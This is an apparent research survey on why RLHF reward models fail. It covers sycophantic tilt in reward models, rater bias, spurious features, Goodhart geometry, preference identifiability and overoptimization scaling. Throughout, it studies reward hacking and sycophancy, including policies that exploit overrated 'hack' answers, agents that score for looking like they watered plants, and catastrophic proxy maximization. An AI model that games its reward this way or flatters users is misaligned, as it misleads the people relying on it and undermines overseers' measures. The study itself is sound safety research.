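Very weak optimization can make a policy less sycophantic even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet B(x) is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Very weak optimization would therefore make the policy slightly less sycophantic. Stronger optimization would make it more sycophantic, because it nearly eliminates the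 terrible answers and leaves the ones that win narrowly. At β = 1, the odds of agreement are already 35% higher than in the starting model. The sign of B(x) therefore determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such a tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on those prompts and decreased on the others.

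This is good evidence that the reward model's tilt determines which way behaviour moves, but weaker evidence that raters caused the tilt, because a reward model that cannot distinguish true corrections from false ones might tilt the same way. For evidence about the raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

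### A lean of three percentage points

Raters might also lean because of the conditions they work in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material under pressure may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability becomes

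p = p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting answer higher by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the comforting answer over the other by 3.3.

More labels make such a lean look more trustworthy. With 1,000 independent labels on one pair, a 53% share is about two standard errors from an even split, so a careful analyst might put it down to chance. With 100,000 labels, it is 19 standard errors away. Shared working conditions can correlate raters' judgements, which reduces the information in their labels but leaves the expected three-point lean unchanged. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent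 raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. Their numbers are illustrative, and their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material, rather than from preference labelling. They accept that if raters' moods vary independently around a stable preference, the effects average out like any other noise. Their case depends on a persistent bias in one direction, which nobody has yet shown in preference data.

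### A true part and a spurious part

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α is the weight on the true part. Like independent noise, s has no effect on average acceptability under a KL penalty if it has the same distribution at every level of q. The spurious part does harm when it is larger on worse answers.

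Gans gives an example with three possible answers and α = 0.6.

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

At the start, the average answer has a 74.3% chance of being acceptable. The reward looks excellent, correlating at 0.88 with true acceptability, because the hack is rare and the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Weakening the penalty first shifts probability from the fair answer to the good one, and acceptability rises to about 86% near β = 0.035. The hack then begins to displace the good answer, and acceptability falls to 78% at β = 0.01 and 55% at β = 0.005, approaching 40% as the penalty vanishes.

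Here, an error that every retrained copy would share produces the whole overoptimization curve, including the fall below the starting level. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this error, because only one in fifty of the starting model's answers is a hack, and a small test set might contain none.

### Very large outcome spaces

In Gans's example, a developer who noticed the hack could correct its score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that such repairs cannot keep up with a sufficiently capable agent in a complex world, because there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually patch any particular one.

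Marklund and colleagues argue that an untrained robot acting at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function. They call the value obtained in the harmless case V₀ and the much lower value in the dangerous case V̄, and they count performance below some threshold V† between the two as catastrophic.

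The main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward if an agent that optimizes it perfectly is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ/2)).

Here Bern(v) is a coin that lands heads with probability v, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes an unrelated one. The quantity p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. It matters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must rank enough of them that the agent can reach at least one.

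Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits. A comparison label supplies at most one bit, so the laboratory would need at least 2.3 million labels, a large but not impossible number. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be far worse. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes.

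The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. But reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the bound stays large if the agent can reach either all of a cluster or none of it. This is also a strong assumption, and they leave more realistic forms of generalization to later work. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information can be enough for a useful proxy if the agent optimizes weakly enough.

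This fault is closer to coverage error than to misspecification under the test of unlimited labels, because enough information about enough outcomes would remove it. The claim is that nobody could collect enough. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026), the same researchers refine their standard of comparison. They compare an agent with two baselines, what would happen if nobody deployed it and a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the first baseline but far better than the second.

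### The reply from the noise view

Several of these faults would shrink with better data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes a hand-written metric better than a learned reward. A rater who compares whole answers can respond to any quality that shows in them, including those nobody thought to list, which a metric built from clicks and revenue cannot do. Designers can also revise a judgement that omits something. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to promote at the start, because they are scarce, and become the wrong ones only after the best point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates to the proxy can give steady improvement, provided that the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough.

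Part of the sycophantic tilt measured on 30–40% of prompts may also be noise, specifically estimation error, because the public reward models learned from finite datasets. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates across different reward models, but the prompts that tilt may differ between models. Even where raters cause the tilt, different raters might help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief in the prompt.

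If the proxy is within ε of the target for every policy the agent could choose, the policy that maximizes the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overestimate the chosen policy by at most ε and underestimate the best policy by at most ε. Keeping the largest error small is therefore enough, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which sets out this bound, warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches.

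Much of this reply supports the view that the reward measures the wrong thing. New raters, new instructions and a revised list of attributes all change what the labels measure, so they are remedies for misspecification. A laboratory that believed its problem was noise would have no reason to choose them over collecting more labels the old way.

### What this view predicts

If the reward measures the wrong thing, more labels from the same source should bring the overoptimization curve closer to a fixed shape that still has a peak, and the gold reward may end below its starting level. Testing this prediction requires a gold reward that is defined separately from the labels. If the gold reward supplies the labels, the experiment cannot reproduce a bias in human raters, because the labels match the target by construction.

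Reward models trained separately on labels from the same source should overrate the same outputs, so averaging them should recover little of the loss. In a verifier, a consistent false positive that the policy can find and repeat should do more damage than random mistakes at the same overall rate.

This view predicts that new human raters with the same instructions and tastes as the original raters will approve of the optimized outputs, because the reward model has learned what such people like. Experts, raters with time to check the facts, and anyone who measures the omitted attribute directly should find the decline. In causal tests, adding agreement or length while holding quality fixed should move the score in the same direction in every retrained copy of the reward model.

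## Two further views: unfamiliar outputs, and causes that labels cannot separate

Some researchers reject the choice between noise and misspecification. One view is that a reward model can be good enough on the kind of output it learned from and fail only on the outputs that optimization finds. Gao and colleagues favoured this explanation for the falling gold reward in their experiments. Another view is that labels alone cannot show whether noise or misspecification is the cause, because the same labels fit several combinations of what raters want and how they err.

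### A fixed error that turns harmful

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall of the target reward geometrically. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step. They describe each policy by a list, η, of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. Each list is a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's total reward is η · R, the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action. Raising a reward therefore means moving through the solid in a fixed direction.

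The proxy and the target each have a direction, and the angle between them measures how well they agree. At 0° they rank all policies identically. If the angle is under 90°, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains target reward at first. When it reaches a face, it can no longer move in that direction, so it moves along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest, which may lower the target reward.

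Suppose the angle between the proxy and target directions is 30°. Until the agent reaches a face, each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy reward and 0.87 (the cosine of 30°) to the target reward. If the face deflects the agent by 70°, each unit adds only 0.34 to the proxy reward. If the agent has turned away from the target direction, it moves at 100° to it and the target reward falls by 0.17 per unit, but if it has turned towards the target direction, it moves at 40° to it and the target reward rises by 0.77 per unit.

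The proxy is as accurate at the face as at the start, because neither the proxy reward nor the true reward changes. The constant error is harmless while everything can still be improved at once and becomes harmful when that is no longer possible, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of shared resources.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If θ is the largest angle that the designers think possible, training should end at the first policy π_i for which

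(J(π_{i+1}) − J(π_i)) / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < m · sin θ.

J is the total proxy reward, so the left side is the rate at which the agent gains proxy reward per unit of movement. m is that rate when the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the target is 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half of m. At that point the agent is moving at more than 60° to the proxy, so it could be moving at more than 90° to the target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the rate only falls during training, this stopping point has the best worst-case target reward of any policy along the path.

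Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small simulated worlds such as grids, trees and random networks of states. The target reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs, but this figure is for randomly drawn pairs of rewards, not proxies that a designer would choose. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops in case the next turn is away from the target, even when the turn is actually towards it. The rule also needs a trustworthy upper limit on the angle, and its guarantee fails if that limit is too low. They suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgements of the target itself.

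### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in terms of a proxy that works only for familiar behavior. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the target reward on the states and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less target reward than the reference policy does. Average speed, one of Pan and colleagues' traffic proxies, meets the definition of a proxy under normal human driving but stops working once cars block the slip road, which human drivers rarely do.

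The definition permits any error, however large, on outputs that the reference policy never produces. It still limits the damage from optimization. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the target plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target. A policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², where

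χ² = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1,

averaged over outputs y from the optimized policy. It follows that

target gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

This bound can be close to the true change in acceptability, as in Gans's example of three answers, where the starting model produces an overrated hack 2% of the time and the correlation is 0.88. Near the peak, at β = 0.035, χ² is 0.94, and the bound guarantees that acceptability has risen by at least 8.7 percentage points. The true rise is 11.9. At β = 0.005, χ² is 23, and the bound allows a loss of up to 20 points, while the true loss is 18.8. Between these two settings χ² grows about 25-fold, but KL divergence grows only from 0.60 to 2.30, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues argue on these grounds for penalizing χ² instead of KL divergence.

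Whether a proxy counts as good depends on the weight given to each output. Correlation under the reference policy weights each answer by how often the model gives it, and Gans's proxy scores highly on this measure. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use weights all answers equally, and by that measure Gans's proxy and target are exactly 90° apart, which means they don't agree at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five settings. Three came from Pan and colleagues. In one of these, insulin, they reversed the earlier choice by using the patient's health as the target and cost as the proxy. The fourth was a chatbot, where a large reward model stood in for the target and a smaller one was the proxy. The fifth was a toy world in which a robot scores for watering tomatoes but also for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered. The table gives the target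 reward in each setting.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy optimized freely | Proxy optimized with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five settings, the proxy and target were correlated under the reference policy, but optimizing the proxy without constraint pushed the target reward below its starting level. Only the chatbot's proxy was a learned reward model, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the other four failures. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their problem as a misspecified reward and contrast it with a lack of coverage in training data. Several different causes can therefore make a correlation hold at first and then break down.

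### Why coverage error resembles both

Coverage error can produce this symptom in a learned reward model even when the labels are accurate. Suppose the quality of an answer rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then falls at the same rate. Raters see only answers of up to 200 words. A reward model that fits a straight line to their judgements learns that longer answers are better, which is true throughout its training data. It scores a 1,000-word answer 9 points above a 100-word one, although the longer answer is 5 points worse.

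Suppose we retrain the model many times on fresh labels for the same kind of answer, and the slope of the line varies between copies by about 0.05 points per 100 words. Compared with a 100-word answer, the copies then disagree by about 0.05 points on how much better a 200-word answer is, and by about 0.45 points on how much better a 1,000-word answer is. This growing disagreement looks like noise, and new labels can fix the error as they would fix noise, if they cover long answers and the model can fit a curve.

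In other respects the error behaves like misspecification. Every copy overrates the 1,000-word answer by about 14 points, which is 30 times the disagreement between copies, and more ratings of short answers would never correct this. The error also has a consistent direction, so a policy can steadily raise its score by adding words. It could not do this if the copies overrated and underrated long answers at random.

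A laboratory has to change which outputs the raters see to separate coverage error from misspecification. If raters label the optimized outputs and a reward model retrained on those labels still scores them too high, coverage error was not the main cause.

### Many wants fit the same behaviour

The second view starts from the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

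Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Armstrong and Mindermann list some extreme cases. The person may want nothing and simply be built to act this way. They may be perfectly rational and want exactly to perform each action they perform. Or they may want the opposite and always choose the worst action for getting it. More generally, if planner p and reward R fit, so does −R paired with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because each of these pairs also predicts the new behaviour.

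The same is true of labels. A rater whose true values are −r, and who tends to pick the answer they value less, produces the same Bradley–Terry probabilities as a rater whose values are r. More realistically, a rater who keeps choosing flattering answers may like flattery, or may want accuracy and mistake flattering answers for accurate ones. In the second case, the reward model has learned the rater's mistakes as though they were values.

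Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into one for any of the extreme pairs, so those pairs are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of p and R also adds almost no length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A sensible account of a person is longer because it must specify each bias and its strength, such as how far an irrelevant number sways someone's valuation of wine as opposed to chocolate.

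The proof depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The claim that sensible accounts are complex is a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious objection that nobody would believe raters want the opposite of what they choose. Because people often judge one another's mistakes similarly, the two researchers infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions are not in the data, so somebody has to build them in.

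### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what infinite data would determine if raters were noisily rational in exactly the way Bradley–Terry prescribes. If people compare all possible stretches of behaviour, including single steps, their choices determine the reward completely, except for events that cannot happen. If they compare only whole episodes, their choices leave some freedom in how the reward is spread over the steps of an episode.

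Raters who never err are less informative than noisy ones, because their choices show only the order of the options. Noisy raters' choices also show the size of the gaps between options, since under Bradley–Terry a more lopsided preference implies a wider gap. This inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the noise has a different form, the same preference percentages imply different gaps, and collecting more labels does not correct the error. Skalse and colleagues accept that real people are unlikely to match the assumed form perfectly.

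Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy. For most kinds of data this holds while the environment stays the same, but it can fail when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two results with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each result, and another gives 11 for the first and −9 for the second. Both average 1 point, so demonstrations of good behaviour cannot distinguish them. If the first result later becomes 90% likely, the action still averages 1 point under the first function but 9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from data such as demonstrations can be wrong by any amount wherever the environment has changed. This error could look like coverage error because it appears only in new conditions, but more demonstrations in the old environment would not remove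 it.

### When consistent people look random

Misspecification can also look like noise. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns from people how to carry a cup to a table. The robot assumes that a person chooses a path x with probability proportional to exp(−ρ · cost(x)). The cost is a weighted sum of features that the designers listed in advance, and ρ measures how rational the person seems. At ρ = 0 the person moves at random, and at very large ρ they almost always take the lowest-cost path. The robot estimates ρ together with the weights.

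The designers listed three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues then gave the robot three demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Could the robot's features express its aim? | Inferred weights | Inferred rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed path that keeps the cup close to the table | Yes | Correct | Highest available |
| Real person's attempt to do the same | Yes | Correct, with less certainty | Moderately high |
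| Computed path that keeps the cup away from the person's body | No | Spread over all possibilities | Lowest |

The last path was perfect for its purpose, but the robot rated it as close to random because distance from the person was not among its features. The same could happen to a reward model. Suppose a rater always picks the shorter answer, and the model can detect only tone. If tone and length are unrelated in the pairs it is given, the model can do no better than predict an even split, just as it would for a rater who chose at random.

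Bobu and colleagues use this weakness as a warning sign by having the robot ask for clarification or ignore a correction when every setting of the weights implies low rationality. But this sign cannot distinguish a missing feature from real carelessness. They also warn that a robot may explain an unfamiliar aim fairly well with the features it has and attribute the rest to slight noise. That risk rises as the model becomes more flexible, so the warning sign may be weakest for the large neural networks used as reward models. The experiments by Bobu and colleagues used only a few features. As a remedy, they suggest much more, and more varied, input, until no single set of weights can explain it all.

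### Three raters and four answers

Raters who want different things produce a similar illusion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that, with unlimited labels and all pairs compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it would win against the others.

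Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and three raters compare four answers without making any mistakes. Two raters want brevity. The third wants a warning above all, and would prefer even a refusal to an answer without one.

| Answer | Rank for raters 1 and 2 | Rank for rater 3 | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief, no warning | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| B: brief, one warning | 2 | 1 | 78% |
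| C: long, many warnings | 3 | 2 | 44% |
| D: refusal | 4 | 3 | 11% |

The reward model ranks B above A, although two out of three raters prefer A. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A 61% of the time, but it wins only 33% of the time. If the laboratory had collected labels only on A and B, the model would have ranked A first. Adding two answers that nobody likes best reverses the order, so the laboratory's choice of which outputs to label is part of the cause.

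With enough labels, an analyst could see that no single set of scores reproduces these percentages, but finding the reason is harder. Three changeable raters, each wanting brevity two times out of three and caution the third, would give the same percentages. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when a laboratory pools labels anonymously, they affect the trained model only through how often each answer wins each comparison. The model would therefore be the same in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds raters who have no preference but must pick something, and concludes that no statistical method can separate these kinds of disagreement using anonymous two-way choices.

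The labels also can't determine which answer is better on average. If raters 1 and 2 would barely notice the warning and rater 3 thinks leaving it out is dangerous, B is better. If rater 3 cares only mildly and the other two find warnings infuriating, A is better. All three would give the same labels in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons can always recover average value when there is hidden context. They also show that if the hidden differences vary independently from one output to the next with the same distribution, the learned order matches the order of average value, and treating disagreement as noise does no harm.

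Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Much of the conflict in the combined labels came from two sets of instructions, but someone who saw only those labels might blame careless raters.

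### Evidence that could separate the causes

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each output a range of possible values. They compute the share of the variation in value that the outputs explain, and attribute the rest to hidden context. With one version of their method, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without being given any information about it. This is promising, but the range is hard to determine. An output that wins 84% of comparisons might lead by one point on average with a spread of one, or by two points with a spread of two. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone do not determine both the average and the spread, but that adding two yes-or-no labels per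 output does. Each label records whether the output's value exceeds a fixed threshold.

Records of who gave each label also help. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use annotators' backgrounds to discard careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data with known answers, their method recovered those answers better than traditional ways of pooling labels. It can only detect differences that follow the recorded backgrounds. Background also seems to be a poor guide to carelessness, since Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict an annotator's inconsistency from demographic or psychological traits. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between topics than between annotators. Asking the same person the same question twice would test consistency more directly, and would distinguish the three steady raters in the example from the three changeable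 ones.

The time raters take may also be informative. People tend to decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when a noisy judgement is most likely to flip. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times improve the recovery of preferences even when choice data are plentiful. If raters split two to one, quick decisions would suggest that they hold firm and opposite views, while slow ones would suggest that they are nearly indifferent. These inferences again need assumptions about noise. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), assuming symmetric noise is enough to predict which option people prefer in a new choice, but predicting how often they will choose each option requires a stricter assumption. A laboratory would also have to allow for the extra time it takes to read long answers.

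Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources with different ambiguities narrows the possibilities more than using either alone. They note, however, that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. This helps with the ambiguity that remains after one has assumed how people err, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which concerns the assumption itself.

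*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also relies on several environments, and proves that one can isolate the features that determine the reward if the environments differ only in spurious features. For instance, answers might be long in one dataset and short in another while raters' standards stay the same. But the proof assumes that length is spurious. If raters value length for good reason, the method would remove part of the target reward, and one could not detect this from the labels.

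## Does more data close the gap? Overoptimization curves

An overoptimization curve plots gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model. If noise causes the gap, more labels should raise this curve towards the proxy reward, but if misspecification causes it, extra labels should eventually stop changing the curve while it is still below the proxy reward. If the reward model instead fails on unfamiliar outputs, the benefit of more labels should depend on which outputs people label, and more comparisons of the usual kind should help only slowly.

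### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured such curves using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which rose and later fell.

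Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's gold reward to zero, they found that two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000.

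Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at n = 100, where the KL divergence is 3.6, gold reward would return to its starting level at a KL divergence of 14.5, which takes about 5 million samples. Independent noise cannot push gold reward below its starting level under best-of-n, so the curve beyond that point would be the most useful part for diagnosis, but few experiments could reach it.

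A peak's position also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Policy size mattered less. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This suggests that the overoptimization came mainly from the reward model, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

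With a 12-million-parameter reward model, larger datasets gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The gain came from new comparisons rather than longer training, since four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. But α and β did not follow a clean pattern as the dataset grew, so these experiments don't show how quickly more data closes the gap.

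### What α and β measure

The proxy reward rose roughly linearly with d. If independent normal noise were the only fault, the gold reward would also rise linearly, with λ times the slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between α and the proxy's steeper slope as the effect of selecting for noise (regressional Goodhart). They attribute β, which bends the curve downwards, mostly to failure on unfamiliar outputs (extremal Goodhart). In their experiments, β decreased smoothly as reward model size increased, which they interpret as larger models being more robust.

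The labels in these experiments contained no random error, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. Overoptimization still appeared, so it does not require label noise. Sampling noise could still have contributed, because each proxy learned from a finite sample of pairs, and a proxy trained on a different sample might have overrated different answers.

A low α also doesn't establish that the error is noise in the sense of the retraining test. A length bonus like proxy B's, which every retrained copy shares, would lower α just as much. In the reinforcement learning formula, α isn't the initial slope, because the slope is infinite at d = 0. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of natural units would change the ratio of α to β, so the division between the two depends partly on convention.

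The interpretation of β has a different problem. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study mild optimization over a fixed pool of items, where nothing unfamiliar can appear. They reweight the items as the optimal policy under a strong KL penalty would. For small KL divergence, they prove that the average gain in quality is approximately

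A·d + B·d², with

A = √2 · E[JZ] and B = E[JZ²] − ⅔ · E[JZ] · E[Z³].

Here J is an item's quality minus the average, and Z is its proxy score in standard deviations from the average. The formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β.

B can be negative even if the proxy is perfect. With a perfect proxy, B equals one third of the skewness of quality multiplied by its standard deviation. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and a skewness of −0.75, which means that the worst answers lie further from the average than the best ones. Then A is 1.41 and B is −0.25. Extending this curve would predict a peak at a KL divergence of 8, but optimizing a perfect proxy never lowers quality. A positive β fitted to the early part of a curve may therefore mean only that good answers are running out. An observed fall in quality, such as Gao and colleagues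 found, is much better evidence of a fault in the proxy.

### What ten times more labels buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of data. In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A laboratory has M comparisons, and its policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from a starting model that ignores quality. They prove that

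average gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first of the proof's two limits comes from the KL budget. Very good responses are rare under the starting model, so favouring them increases the KL divergence from that model. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimising over t gives σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The laboratory has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that highest draw is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues describe a way of choosing pairs that makes the gain grow at the same rate as this bound, even when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

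Gains therefore grow roughly as √min(log M, K), so they increase very slowly with M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises √log M from 2.63 to 3.03, or by 15%. Going from 100,000 to a million raises it by 10%. Doubling √log M from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The bound also suggests that ten times as many labels justify about ten times as many samples, since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n.

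To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each of four formulas explained for the smallest proxy, across ten dataset sizes.

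| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

For this proxy, √log M and log M fit the data almost equally well, although √log M fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Under either formula, each additional label helps much less than the one before.

Another set of runs used labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The peak still grew with √log M, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. This noise is milder than flipping a third of the labels at random, because Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality.

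In a simple noise model, error variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels. If λ were 0.5 at 1,000 comparisons, it would be 0.91 at 10,000 and 0.99 at 100,000, so most of the improvement would come from the first tenfold increase. The measured peak instead kept rising from 600 comparisons to 300,000, in slowly shrinking steps. This better fits coverage error of the kind in the proof, where the limit comes from responses that nobody has labelled.

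The comparison is not decisive, because a neural network's estimation error may shrink much more slowly than the simple model assumes. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the extra labels both helped average out noise and covered more prompts. An experiment that added the same number of labels to the original two prompts could separate these effects.

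Collecting new labels between rounds of optimization also helps. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased from round to round, as a formula from Gao and colleagues predicts. The improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### Training directly on the comparisons

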